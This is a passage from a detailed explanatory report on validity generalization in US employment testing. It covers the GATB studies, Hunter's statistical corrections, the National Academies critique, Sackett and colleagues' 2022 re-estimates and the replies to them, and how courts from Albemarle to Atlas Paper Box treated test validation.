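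The .60 came from the general literature on performance ratings, since only four GATB studies had compared ratings by different supervisors. None of the studies recorded how widely applicants' scores varied, so Hunter assumed that the applicants for any one job varied as much as the whole workforce. The rise from .25 to .45 therefore depends on two assumptions, which the committee and later researchers disputed.

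The corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict the true performance of all applicants, which an employer would not observe. An employer that compared its current workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings would still expect a correlation of about .25.

### Did workplaces differ at all?

The method can support two claims. The weaker is that a test has some useful validity in almost every workplace, although the amount may vary. The stronger, which Schmidt and Hunter suspected was true, is that for a given job and type of test, the true validity is the same everywhere and the differences between studies are all noise. The stronger claim is more useful to an employer because, if it is true, the average of past studies is a better estimate of a test's validity at the employer's own plant than a small local study would be.

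The calculations usually left some variation unexplained, as they do for the GATB. Schmidt and colleagues argued that most of it came from errors the method could not correct, such as typing and arithmetic mistakes in old reports. When they refined the method and applied it to a large collection of studies, the average share of the variation they could explain rose from 70% to 82%.

They also cited three projects in which one research team had used the same tests and performance measures at many organizations and checked the data carefully. One was the electric utilities' pooled study of power plant operators. In these projects, noise accounted for all of the variation between sites, on average.

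Two other studies tested situational specificity more directly. If a test's validity depends on the workplace, repeated studies of the same job in the same workplace should give similar results. Instead, the results varied about as much as those from different workplaces usually do, and sampling error was enough to explain the variation. This is strong evidence against the old practice of treating one small local study as a reliable measurement. It is weaker evidence that workplaces never differ, because small samples would also hide modest real differences.

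### From 515 studies to 12,000 jobs

The Employment Service went further and used the method to cover jobs that nobody had studied. The GATB has twelve short tests, including vocabulary, arithmetic, comparing names and moving pegs on a board, which yield nine aptitude scores. Since 1947 the Service had set minimum scores for each occupation, based on studies of its workers. By 1970, according to Salgado and Moscoso, it had validated the test's scores for 446 occupations. The fourth edition of the Labor Department's catalogue of jobs, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, published in 1977, had 12,099 definitions, according to the National Academies.

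Hunter combined the nine aptitudes into three broader scores: cognitive, perceptual (such as spotting differences between shapes or names) and psychomotor. He then sorted jobs into five families, using the Dictionary's existing codes for how workers in each occupation deal with data, people and things. The table shows the results for job performance and excludes studies that measured success in training. The observed correlations come from the committee's recalculation of Hunter's studies, and the corrected ones are Hunter's own.

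| Job family | Workers studied | Cognitive, observed | Cognitive, corrected | Psychomotor, observed | Psychomotor, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Setting up machines, precision work | 1,142 | .31 | .56 | .20 | .30 |
| II. Feeding and unloading machines | 1,155 | .14 | .23 | .35 | .48 |
| III. Synthesizing information | 2,424 | .30 | .58 | .17 | .21 |
| IV. Analyzing, compiling, computing | 12,705 | .27 | .51 | .21 | .32 |
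| V. Copying and comparing | 13,367 | .20 | .40 | .27 | .43 |

Cognitive scores predicted performance better in more complex jobs, and psychomotor scores predicted it best in the simplest ones. The Service therefore weighted the three scores differently for each job family and gave every applicant five overall scores, one for each family.

According to Madigan and colleagues, the Service justified the extension by treating the jobs in the 515 studies as representative of all 12,000 in the Dictionary. Since every job in the Dictionary belonged to one of the five families, the Service concluded that the test was valid for every job there.

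This was a larger step than applying one plant's results to the same job at another plant. Hunter's studies covered only about one occupation in 25, and about half of the studies dated from the 1940s and 1950s. About 85% of the workers in the table came from families IV and V. The committee accepted that a test's validity in some jobs can be expected to hold in similar jobs that nobody has studied. It thought the GATB results would roughly hold for the kinds of jobs the Employment Service usually filled, which is a narrower conclusion than validity for every job in the economy.

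The National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*, another chapter of the review, explains how a local office used the system. Suppose a company asked for bookkeeping clerks. The staff looked up the job's code in the Dictionary and assigned the job to family IV. They then called in applicants from their files, starting with those who had the highest family IV scores. The company could add its own requirements, such as two years' experience, and veterans had priority. At least 25 states were using the system in some offices by 1986, and 40 by 1989.

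### The narrower route in the 1978 Guidelines

Section 7B of the 1978 Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations, set the conditions for using a validation study done elsewhere. The profession calls this transportability.

Suppose a county hospital wants to hire billing clerks with a test that another hospital has checked against the job performance of 150 clerks. The original study must clearly show that the test is valid, by the same technical standards that apply to a local study. The county hospital must also show, using a job analysis from each hospital, that the two groups of clerks perform "substantially the same major work behaviors". If the first hospital never wrote a job analysis, or if its clerks mostly answer phones while the county's clerks check insurance codes, the county cannot rely on the study.

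The original study must also have examined whether the test is fair to each racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up a significant part of the county's labor market. If it did not, and the county has too few clerks to investigate fairness itself, the county may use the test until it has enough clerks or a study elsewhere finds the test unfair. Even if all these conditions are met, section 7D bars the county from relying on the study if something else about the two settings is likely to affect validity significantly.

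Under section 7B, a study done at one site can support using a test at another if the tasks are alike. Validity generalization relies instead on mental abilities that jobs have in common, so a study of machinists can count as evidence about clerks. Proponents saw this as an advantage, since an employer rarely finds a published study of the exact job it is filling. Critics thought it removed a safeguard, because a job analysis might have shown that a clerk's job consisted mainly of calming angry patients, which the GATB does not measure.

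The Guidelines provided for evaluating new ways of showing validity "as they become accepted by the psychological profession", and they did not rule out other professionally acceptable techniques. An employer could argue that validity generalization qualified. But section 9 prohibited assuming that a test was valid because of its reputation or wide use, and an agency could argue that a claim of validity for 12,000 jobs came close to such an assumption.

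The Employment Service's program also departed from the Guidelines by ranking applicants from the top score down. The agencies warned that evidence good enough for a pass-fail test might not justify ranking if ranking screened out more members of one group. Madigan and colleagues reported in 1986 that the EEOC had said nothing about the program, and they thought the agency was unlikely to accept the method. Judges differed on whether to accept it.

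### What employers and vendors saved

Employers who used the Employment Service's program did not need a validation study or a detailed job analysis, because the Dictionary's code was enough to place a job in its family. The local office tested and ranked applicants for free, and a federal agency assured employers that the ranking was sound. The method helped small employers most, because they had too few workers for a meaningful study of their own.

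Vendors of general ability tests could make a similar argument. If such tests were valid almost everywhere, a vendor could use one summary of past research to support sales to hundreds of clients. Consultants who sold local studies had more to lose. Skipping the local study saves money, but the employer never learns whether the test works for its own jobs, and researchers lose the data they would need to notice a test getting worse. The committee concluded that validity generalization did not remove the need for continuing studies of different jobs, or of the same jobs at different times.

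### The productivity claims

The Employment Service promoted the program as a way to make the country richer. In one report, it said the program could improve American productivity by $50 to $100 billion in the coming year, and added, "Sound ridiculous? Not at all." Hunter estimated a gain of $79.36 billion a year for employers who hired through the Service.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims* shows how Hunter reached that figure. The calculation used a formula from 1946 for what an employer gains per worker per year by hiring the top scorers instead of hiring at random:

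gain = r × s × A.

Here r is the test's correlation with productivity, s is the standard deviation of workers' productivity, and A is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. Hunter used .5 for r and 40% of wages for s. If employers hired only the top tenth of applicants, A would be 1.76. The gain is then .5 × 40% × 1.76, or about 35% of wages. In 1980 the Service placed 4 million people in jobs paying an average of $16,000 a year, and the average worker stayed 3.6 years. Their total wages over that time came to about $230 billion, and 35% of that is about $80 billion.

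Each input was generous. Hunter based s partly on supervisors' estimates for budget analysts and computer programmers, whom the Service seldom placed. The committee thought 20% was more realistic for the jobs the Service usually filled. It also lowered r to .2, partly because employers already had other ways of choosing workers. Hunter had treated those methods as no better than random selection, and the committee pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the correction for range restriction. If employers had been hiring at random, there would be no reason to think that their workers' scores varied less than their applicants' scores.

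The value of A was the hardest to defend. The economy cannot employ only the top tenth of its workers, even though a single employer can hire only the top tenth of its applicants. Many of the people whom the Service did not place also found jobs elsewhere. Under the committee's assumptions, the estimated gain fell to between $1.5 billion and $10 billion. That gain would go to employers who used the Service, not to the country, because if they hired more of the best workers, other employers would get fewer. Testing benefits the economy only if it matches people to the jobs where their abilities make the most difference.

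Some employers reported benefits. Madigan and colleagues cite a Philip Morris study in which employees chosen with the help of the program succeeded in training more often than those in two comparison groups. But by 1989, when 40 states had adopted the program, researchers had done only a few formal studies of its effects. Budget cuts had derailed the ambitious series of pilot studies that the Service had planned.

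## Was the claim that validity generalizes correct?

The claim was partly correct. Tests of general ability predict supervisors' ratings in almost every kind of job that researchers have studied, so an employer who buys one without running a local study will seldom get a useless test. But the tests predict performance less well than Schmidt and Hunter reported, and their accuracy varies from job to job. Two large reviews support this conclusion, one published by the National Academies committee in 1989 and the other by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues in 2022 (*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*). Psychologists still argue about the 2022 review.

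### Newer studies found weaker correlations

Hunter's figures for the GATB came from 515 studies, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. The Employment Service later gave the committee 264 more from the 1970s and 1980s, which made 755 in total after some that covered the same workers were merged. The two sets had almost the same number of workers, 38,620 and 38,521, but the newer studies were about twice as large on average. All three of the test's broad scores correlated less with performance in the newer studies.

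| Score | Average correlation, 515 older studies | Average correlation, 264 newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | .25 | .21 |
| Perceptual | .25 | .17 |
| Psychomotor | .25 | .13 |

With more than 38,000 workers in each set, chance does not explain differences of this size. The committee tested several other explanations and rejected each as the main cause:

- The newer studies might have used a different measure of performance. In fact 83% of the studies in both sets used on-the-job measures, mainly supervisors' ratings, and the rest used success in training.
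- The newer studies might have covered jobs for which the test works less well. But validity also fell within job families. For jobs in family IV (analyzing, compiling, computing), the cognitive correlation with job performance fell from .27 to .21, and for family I (setting up machines, precision work) it fell from .31 to .15.
- The Service had sought out minority workers for the newer studies, and the test predicted ratings less well for Black workers. But white workers still outnumbered Black workers by about five to one, so this could explain little of the drop.
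- The newer samples might have suffered more from range restriction. They suffered less.
- To find enough minority workers, the Service had pooled employees from many companies, whose supervisors might have had different standards. The committee recalculated the correlations within each company, using raw data from 174 studies, and got essentially the same averages.

Jobs may also have come to need less dexterity, but that would not explain why the other two scores became less predictive. The military's test battery had shown no similar decline. The committee concluded that "the validity drop remains a mystery".

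The committee could not investigate further because the newer studies had no written reports, and without them nobody could check how the Service had chosen the workers or collected the ratings. The older studies did have reports, and when the committee compared 50 of these with the data tape, the numbers matched well. Defenders of the older figures could therefore argue that the newer studies were careless. But the perceptual and psychomotor correlations had already been falling within the older set, in the two job families with enough dated studies to show a trend. The cognitive correlation had held steady in those studies, so the evidence that it really declined is weaker.

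The drop is a problem for validity generalization even if the newer studies had flaws. The method uses the average of past studies to predict how a test will perform, and here the average changed for reasons nobody could identify. The committee could see the change only because the Service had kept running new studies.

### One correlation, several corrections

Hunter corrected the observed correlation for the cognitive score from .25 to .45. The committee agreed in principle with correcting for unreliable ratings and range restriction, but thought Hunter's corrections were too large.

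Hunter had assumed a reliability of .60 for performance ratings. Many psychologists thought this was too low, and the committee preferred .80. To correct for range restriction, Hunter had treated the whole workforce as the applicant pool for every job. The committee objected that people tend to apply for jobs that suit them, and that highly educated people, for example, seldom apply for minimum-wage work. When the committee pooled workers from one job family at a time, the spread of scores in a typical study was between 85 and 93 percent of the spread in the pool, compared with 80 percent under Hunter's approach. Nobody had scores from the actual applicants, so the committee made no correction for range restriction.

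The table shows how the .25 changes under different assumptions. The score ratio is the spread of scores among workers divided by the spread among applicants, and a ratio of 1 means no range restriction.

| Reliability of ratings | Score ratio | Corrected correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 1 | .28 | The committee's recommendation |
| .60 | 1 | .32 | Sackett and colleagues |
| .60 | .85 to .93 | .34 to .37 | Illustration using the committee's ratios for single job families |
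| .60 | .80 | .39 | Illustration using the committee's ratio for all jobs |
| .60 | .67 | .45 | Hunter |

The committee probably corrected too little. Its evidence for high reliability included military job-sample tests, in which trained scorers watch people perform set tasks. These scorers agree with one another more closely than supervisors who rate a year's work. A 1996 analysis cited by Sackett and colleagues put the average reliability of one supervisor's ratings at .52. The committee also said some range restriction undoubtedly existed. For the older studies, .28 is therefore better read as a low estimate than as the most likely value.

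Across all 755 studies, the National Academies put the GATB's average validity at about .30, with about 90% of jobs between .20 and .40. That average is higher than .28, apparently because it describes the best combination of the three scores for each job family rather than the cognitive score alone. The Service's technical reports had given figures of .5 or more.

The test also did not predict performance equally well for everyone in the same job. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* covers 72 GATB studies that each had at least 50 Black workers and 50 nonminority workers, the records' term for people who were not Black, Hispanic, Asian or Native American. The average correlation between scores and performance was .12 for Black workers and .19 for nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was .03 or less, although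 small samples probably account for some of these results. Men and women had similar correlations. The lower correlation alone does not show whether the scores understated how well Black applicants would perform, which also depends on each group's average scores and ratings.

### What Sackett and colleagues found

The committee's lower figures did not become standard. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of research on hiring methods that gave cognitive ability tests a validity of .51. That figure came from Hunter's older GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs, in which correcting for unreliable ratings raised the observed correlation from .28 to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. By 2023 the summary had been cited more than 6,500 times.

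Sackett and colleagues challenged the correction for range restriction, which had also raised the figures for many other hiring methods. Their argument depends on the difference between predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance after they are hired, and concurrent studies, which test people who already work for the employer. Normally, only predictive studies show how widely applicants' scores vary, so researchers had averaged the range restriction in the few predictive studies that reported it and applied that average to every study. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, and most of those probably had little range restriction.

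If a company hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a test, the spread of scores among the people it hires will be only .60 of the spread among all applicants, so a study of these workers needs a large correction. Another company might hire the top half by interview and test its workers later for a study. If interview ratings correlate .50 with test scores, which is near the top of the range that Sackett and colleagues found for different hiring methods, the spread of test scores will still be .92 of the spread among applicants. A correlation of .25 between test scores and job performance at the second company should then rise only to about .27. Applying the first company's correction would raise it to about .40.

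Some researchers had estimated range restriction from hiring rates, which assumes that employers choose people by the test alone. Sackett and colleagues illustrated the error with data from 174 colleges, which admitted 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had selected students only by SAT score, the spread of scores among applicants would have been 1.54 times the spread among enrolled students, but it was actually 1.2 times. Both errors affected an analysis of European studies of ability tests, in which corrections raised the average correlation from .29 to .62.

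The .51 had a slightly different flaw. Hunter estimated the applicants' spread by pooling workers from all the GATB studies, and concluded that the spread within a typical job was .67 of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a ratio this low would require that employers had already chosen their workers by a method that correlated .80 or more with the GATB, and had hired only about one applicant in ten or twenty. They thought it implausible that nearly all the employers had done this. In the 264 newer GATB studies, the ratio was .94.

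Where they found no trustworthy estimate of range restriction, Sackett and colleagues corrected only for unreliable ratings. They combined both sets of GATB studies with the European studies and a smaller British set, and got an average validity of .31 for cognitive ability tests. The table compares some of their estimates with those from 1998. The last column gives the 90% credibility value.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation across settings | 90% of settings above |
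|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | .16 | -.01 |

The figure for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues used a newer and larger collection of studies, not because of the new approach to range restriction.

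Structured interviews now ranked first, but their validity varied widely. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggested describing it as .42 plus or minus .24. Most of the methods at the top of the new ranking are job-specific, so someone has to design questions or exercises for each job. That weakens the commercial case for buying one general test for all jobs. Cognitive tests also had the largest gap between Black and white test-takers, .79 of a standard deviation, compared with .23 for structured interviews. When employers believed that cognitive tests were the best predictor available, they could argue that they would lose good workers by using a method with a smaller gap. The new estimates make that argument much harder to defend.

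### The replies

Sackett and colleagues had written of "previously unnoticed flaws", but Cucina and Hayes replied in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that the National Academies' committee had already objected to using the whole workforce as the applicant pool. They are right about the GATB, but the committee had not made the broader argument that corrections from predictive studies should not be applied to concurrent ones.

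The critics mainly object that Sackett and colleagues replaced a correction that was too large with one that is too small. Cucina and Hayes cite a 1980 analysis of clerical jobs in which predictive and concurrent studies found almost the same observed correlations, .23 and .21. If range restriction were much worse in predictive studies, their correlations should have been lower. The National Academies' committee had also found no consistent difference between the two kinds of GATB study. But we would also expect similar correlations if neither kind of study had much range restriction. The two kinds of study differ in other ways too, since applicants may try harder on a test than employees who take it for research.

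Kulikowski (2023) argued in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for ability even if they never give a test. They require degrees and hold interviews, both of which favor people who would score well, and people gravitate to jobs that match their abilities. This would narrow the range of scores among current workers. But if people sort themselves before applying, the range among applicants is narrower too, and the employer only needs to know how well a test works among applicants. Cucina and Hayes doubted that much sorting happens, because people judge their own ability poorly. They thought the whole workforce was a reasonable comparison for the GATB, whose test-takers were often unemployed people looking for any suitable job.

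Kulikowski also objected that the .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 covers all jobs. This criticism is fair. For the same medium-complexity studies, Sackett and colleagues' approach gives .36, so their change to the correction lowers the estimate by .15 rather than .20.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, described conditions under which concurrent studies can have substantial range restriction. For example, an employer might have hired its current workers with an older ability test and then used them to study a new one. Sackett and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, that researchers should correct for range restriction when they have the information. They thought large restriction was uncommon in concurrent studies because it would require both a very similar earlier test and a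 very low hiring rate. Their estimate of cognitive tests' validity rose only to .36 even when they assumed the most severe range restriction they considered plausible and a lower reliability for ratings.

The most important objection may concern supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes reanalyzed studies from outside the GATB program that had used both ratings and hands-on tests, in which workers carry out job tasks while someone scores them. After a correction for unreliable measurement, but not for range restriction, cognitive tests correlated .49 with the hands-on scores and .27 with the ratings. Supervisors may miss differences in skill, or may reward qualities such as reliability and teamwork that ability tests do not measure. Sackett and colleagues had already argued, in the article Cucina and Hayes were answering, that hands-on tests show what people can do when they are trying their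 hardest, while ratings reflect how they usually work. An employer that trains people to repair radios might care more about what they can do at their best. But the GATB studies used mostly ratings, so the hands-on results do not support the .51 as an estimate of how well the GATB predicted those ratings.

### Studies from this century

The data behind the .51 are more than 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 workers. The average observed correlation was .16, which rose to .22 after corrections for unreliable ratings and, in predictive studies, for range restriction.

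The dispute about corrections cannot explain this decline, because the observed correlation also fell, from .25 in the older GATB studies to .21 in the newer ones and .16 in studies from this century. The studies are not strictly comparable, since the recent ones cover different tests and jobs. Sackett and colleagues discuss the possibility that ratings now depend less on ability because manufacturing jobs have become less common and teamwork more important. Cucina and Hayes find this explanation paradoxical, because jobs have also become more complex, and ability tests have usually predicted performance better in complex jobs.

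The size of the coefficient matters to an employer. In the earlier example, a company fills 20 jobs from 100 applicants, half of whom would be good workers. If the test's validity were .51, hiring the top scorers would give the company about 16 good workers. At .31 it would get 13 or 14, and at .22 about 12, compared with 10 from a lottery. A test with a validity of .22 may still be worth using because it is cheap, but it is a much weaker justification for a large gap in hiring rates.

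The theory's claim that validity is seldom zero has held up best. If true validities follow a bell curve, the estimates for both the older and the recent studies imply that only about 1% to 2% of settings have a validity of zero or less. This supports Schmidt and Hunter against the older belief that an employer could know nothing about a test without a local study.

The claim that validity is uniform has held up much less well. If validities average .31 with a standard deviation of .14, about one setting in ten would have a validity below .13 and another one in ten would be above .49. These figures combine different jobs and tests, so they do not disprove the narrower claim that a test works equally well for the same job at every company. But the Employment Service had applied the GATB to 12,000 different jobs, and an employer cannot tell from the average whether its own job is near the top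 or bottom of the range.

### Why the error lasted

The reasoning behind the corrections was sound, because ratings are unreliable and range restriction hides part of a test's value. But researchers put the wrong numbers into the formulas, and they rarely had the data to check them. In the analysis behind the 1998 figures for interviews, only 14 of 245 studies had reported how widely applicants' scores varied. Sackett and colleagues acknowledged that they had used the same flawed approaches and taught them to their students.

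Local studies might have exposed the problem, but validity generalization gave people a reason to discount them. If a company's own study found a low correlation, they could attribute it to the small sample. They also expected an observed correlation to be somewhat lower than a published, corrected one. After the 2022 paper, practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they had never been able to match the published values in their own work and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

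The people best placed to find the error also benefited from it. Higher validity estimates made tests easier to sell and defend, and raised the standing of the psychologists who recommended them. The same kind of correction inflated the estimates for interviews and several other methods, so sellers of rival methods had little to gain from attacking it. Some psychologists worried about how to tell clients that the profession had overstated the value of its methods, and about losing business to computer scientists selling new hiring tools. None of this shows that anyone knowingly exaggerated the estimates.

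The 1989 review shows that outsiders with access to the data could find much of the problem. But the committee couldn't make researchers or test sellers use its figures, and nine years later the profession's most influential summary still used only the older GATB studies with Hunter's correction. One reviewer of the 2022 paper asked Sackett and colleagues why they hadn't published it 40 years earlier. SIOP, the professional society, eventually publicized the correction to its members in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*. It called the research "groundbreaking" and said that earlier analyses had overestimated the validity of a wide range of hiring methods.

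## What did courts accept as proof that a test was job-related?

Judges decided case by case whether a test was job-related, and they never agreed on how strongly its scores had to predict performance. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an employer's study after comparing it point by point with the EEOC's guidelines. Later courts accepted a wider range of evidence. When employers defended their tests with validity generalization, the result depended mostly on whether anyone had studied the employer's own jobs.

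### A study made for the trial

Albemarle Paper ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where it had once reserved the better-paid skilled jobs for white workers. Workers in those jobs moved up a line of progression as they gained skill. To enter one, an applicant needed a score of 100 on the Beta examination, a nonverbal intelligence test, and about 18 on the Wonderlic. Workers already in the lines did not have to pass the tests to keep their jobs or be promoted, according to Quimbee's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a summary for law students.

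Four months before a lawsuit over its employment tests went to trial, Albemarle Paper hired an industrial psychologist to validate them. He spent half a day at the mill, designed a study, and left the mill's managers to carry it out. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a law teacher's outline, describes the sample as ten groups of jobs near the tops of nine lines of progression. Supervisors compared the 105 workers in these jobs in pairs within each group and said which of the two did the better job.

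The Supreme Court found four defects in the study:

- The results were patchy. Scores on the Beta examination had a significant correlation with the ratings in only three lines. The Wonderlic came in two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four of the ten job groups one form gave a significant result and the other did not.
- The supervisors had no clear standard. Nobody could tell what each of them meant by a better job.
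- The workers held jobs near the top of the ladders, but the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom.
- The workers were experienced, and only four were Black. The applicants who had to take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced, and often not white.

The study also included no analysis of the skills the jobs required. The Court said that an employer could use a test for jobs outside the study only if there were "no significant differences" between those jobs and the ones in the study. Without that analysis, Albemarle could not show this. Later courts relied on this rule when employers presented studies from other workplaces.

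The Court took the patchy results as a sign that the jobs differed. That was probably a mistake, because a correlation among about ten workers has to reach about .63 to be significant. The study's other defects would still have been enough to discredit it. Schmidt, Hunter and Urry published their criticism of such small studies a year after the decision.

The Court judged the study by the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, as the government had urged in its *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. The guidelines were not binding regulations, but the Court gave them "great deference" because they were the enforcing agency's reading of the law. Chief Justice Burger, who had written the *Griggs* opinion, objected in a partial dissent that the majority was applying them too mechanically.

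The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to work out a remedy instead of banning the tests. In the same decision, it told judges to award back pay in most cases of proven discrimination, which made a weak validation study much more expensive for employers.

### Training results as the measure of success

A year later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court was more lenient with the police department of Washington, D.C. The case concerned Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test that the federal Civil Service Commission had written for use across the government. Police applicants had to score at least 40 out of 80 to enter a 17-week training course, and Black applicants failed four times as often as white applicants. The department had no evidence that the scores predicted performance on the job, but a Commission psychologist had found that they predicted results in the training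 course.

The applicants had argued that the test violated the Constitution, and they lost because the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination. Both sides had argued the case as if standards like those of Title VII applied, and the Court also held that predicting success in training was enough to satisfy them. It called this "the much more sensible construction" of the job-relatedness requirement.

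Training results are a practical criterion because the employer gets them within weeks and every recruit takes the same examinations, so they depend less on one supervisor's opinion. But a written test may predict scores on other written tests without predicting much about performance in police work. The Civil Service Commission, which had defended the test, came to share part of this worry. It asked the Court to send the case back so that a judge could check whether the course examinations measured what recruits had learned and whether the course was related closely enough to the job. The Court refused, partly because the department had since changed the course. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, wrote in dissent that the EEOC's rules required more and that the decision could seriously weaken protection against discrimination.

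The ruling's force under Title VII was uncertain. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority, pointed out that the case raised no Title VII question. In 1978 the agencies allowed employers to use training results as a criterion, but only if they measured success properly. Employers also had to show that the training was relevant to the job, a check the Court had declined to order. They could do this by comparing the content of the course with the important parts of the work, or by showing that people who did well in training also did well on the job.

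Courts have continued to examine the criterion as well as the test. In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a physical test for paramedics. The city had compared test scores with performance on simulated tasks, such as lifting a stretcher, but had not adequately shown that the simulations reflected the skills the job requires.

### A workable standard for written exams

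Cities and states hire large numbers of police officers and firefighters with written exams, and many defend those exams with content evidence. The 1978 Guidelines did not accept content evidence for tests of mental traits. Read literally, the Guidelines ruled out content evidence for much of a police exam, such as questions that ask candidates to apply a rule to a set of facts. Applying a rule this way is a mental ability, but officers also do it every day.

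The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled on a challenge to New York City's police exam in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980). According to Public Personnel Law's *Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011), the court rejected a rigid, literal reading of the Guidelines in favor of a "functional" approach. An employer needed a suitable job analysis, reasonably competent test writers, test content related to the job, and a scoring system that picked out the people better able to do it. A city could test an ability, such as remembering details or filling out forms, as long as it was no more abstract than the job required.

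This did not help sellers of general intelligence tests, because the court cited the Wonderlic as an example of a test that measures an inferred ability regardless of context.

New York City still lost, mainly because of how it used the scores. It had ranked candidates by score and hired from the top down, although thousands of them had scores only a few points apart. The court said an employer could rank people this way only if differences in points reflected differences in job performance.

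Suppose an exam has a standard error of measurement of 3 points, meaning that one person's scores on many versions of it would typically vary by about 3 points. If one candidate scores 96 and another scores 95, the chance that the first is really better at what the exam measures is only about 59%, and what it measures may not be useful for the job. An employer that hires in rank order would still choose the first candidate. If the lower-scoring group is mostly Black or Hispanic, hiring on such small, unreliable differences can produce a large disparate impact.

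### Studies from other workplaces

Test publishers could seldom give an employer a study of its own workers, so it mattered whether courts would accept a study done elsewhere. Courts accepted some of these studies before validity generalization became well known. In *Friend v. Leidinger* (1978), the Fourth Circuit appeals court let Richmond, Virginia, rely on a validation study of firefighters in California. Black firefighters had challenged the city's entrance test but had not shown that the work was any different in Richmond. The court thought it absurd to require every town to run its own study.

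Factory jobs were harder to compare. In *Watkins v. Scott Paper Co.* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, which then covered much of the South, refused to presume that all maintenance crafts required the same skills. The employer's expert had offered no proof that the jobs were similar. By contrast, Gulf Oil defended its tests in *Bernard v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1988) with a study in which supervisors had rated the importance of 117 duties and 37 abilities. A judge in a later case cited this as an example of the detailed job analysis that accepted studies always included.

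*Friend* had allowed Richmond to rely on evidence from firefighters in California, who did much the same work. Hunter's case for validity generalization went further. He argued that the evidence for ability tests carried over even between quite different jobs.

### Pegues: a judge accepts Hunter's testimony

Judge Orma Smith of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi was the first to accept that argument, in *Pegues v. Miss. State Employment Service* (1980). Four Black residents of Bolivar County had sued over the local employment office, which referred job seekers to employers, claiming among other things that its aptitude tests kept Black applicants out of jobs. The tests were short versions of the GATB for factory table workers, licensed practical nurses and nurse aides. The Labor Department had studied workers in each occupation, but not in Bolivar County.

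The plaintiffs argued that a test valid in one place might be invalid in another where the duties or applicants differed. Hunter, testifying for the federal government, said that research had shown otherwise. Judge Smith agreed, finding that differences in location, duties and applicants did not perceptibly change validity, and that even "gross changes in job duties did not destroy validity". He also noted that the plaintiffs had not identified any difference between the jobs in the studies and the same jobs in the county.

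The decision gave validity generalization less support than it appeared to. Judge Smith had also found that the tests had not been shown to have a disparate impact, so the government did not need to justify them. In *Pegues v. Mississippi State Employment Service* (1983), the Fifth Circuit upheld that finding and declined to consider the dispute over expert testimony on validity. It ruled against the state for race and sex discrimination in referrals in 1969 and 1970, but that ruling did not concern the quality of the tests.

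On the practical nurse test, 13 of 29 Black applicants failed, compared with none of 37 white applicants. The pass rates were 55% and 100%, a ratio of 0.55, well below the four-fifths mark. But the plaintiffs had given inconsistent figures for the size of the group, and the court thought that a few missing scores could change the result in so small a sample. If their figures had been consistent, the Fifth Circuit might have had to rule on Hunter's theory six years before another appeals court did.

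Hunter was less persuasive in a dispute over Detroit's fire department exams. In *Van Aken v. Young* (1982), the trial judge wrote that Hunter admitted knowing nothing specific about the department's training academy. Hunter could not explain how someone in a wheelchair who got the top written score could be an active firefighter. He also testified that cognitive ability correlated highly with being a good lemon picker. The wheelchair example is a little unfair, since Hunter's claim was about average performance and no fire department would hire on a written score alone. But it shows how odd the claim that cognitive tests are valid for nearly every job sounded to a judge who wanted evidence about firefighting.

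### Atlas Paper Box: an expert who never saw the office

The most important ruling on validity generalization was *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Atlas Paper Box Company* (1989), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states. Atlas made paper products in Chattanooga and had 25 to 30 clerical workers. Starting in 1969, it gave clerical applicants the Wonderlic, a test that Duke Power and Albemarle had also used. Atlas tried the test informally on managers, their family members and some clerks, but never formally checked whether scores predicted job performance.

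Wonderlic's manual suggested a minimum score of 25 for secretaries, 21 for typists, 19 for file clerks and 18 for telephone operators. Atlas required 25 for everyone, saying that its clerks had to do several kinds of work and that it wanted especially productive people. Of the 699 white applicants who took the test, 148 (21.2%) reached 25, as did 3 of the 52 Black applicants (5.8%). The Black pass rate was 27.4% of the white rate, a figure that the four-fifths rule would compare with 80%. One of the judges mistakenly gave 27.4% as the white pass rate.

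Between 1969 and 1984 Atlas hired 121 of 828 white applicants for its office and none of 63 Black applicants. If it had hired Black applicants at the same rate as white ones, it would have hired about nine. Atlas argued that two Black employees who did some clerical work elsewhere in the company should count, but they did not work in the office.

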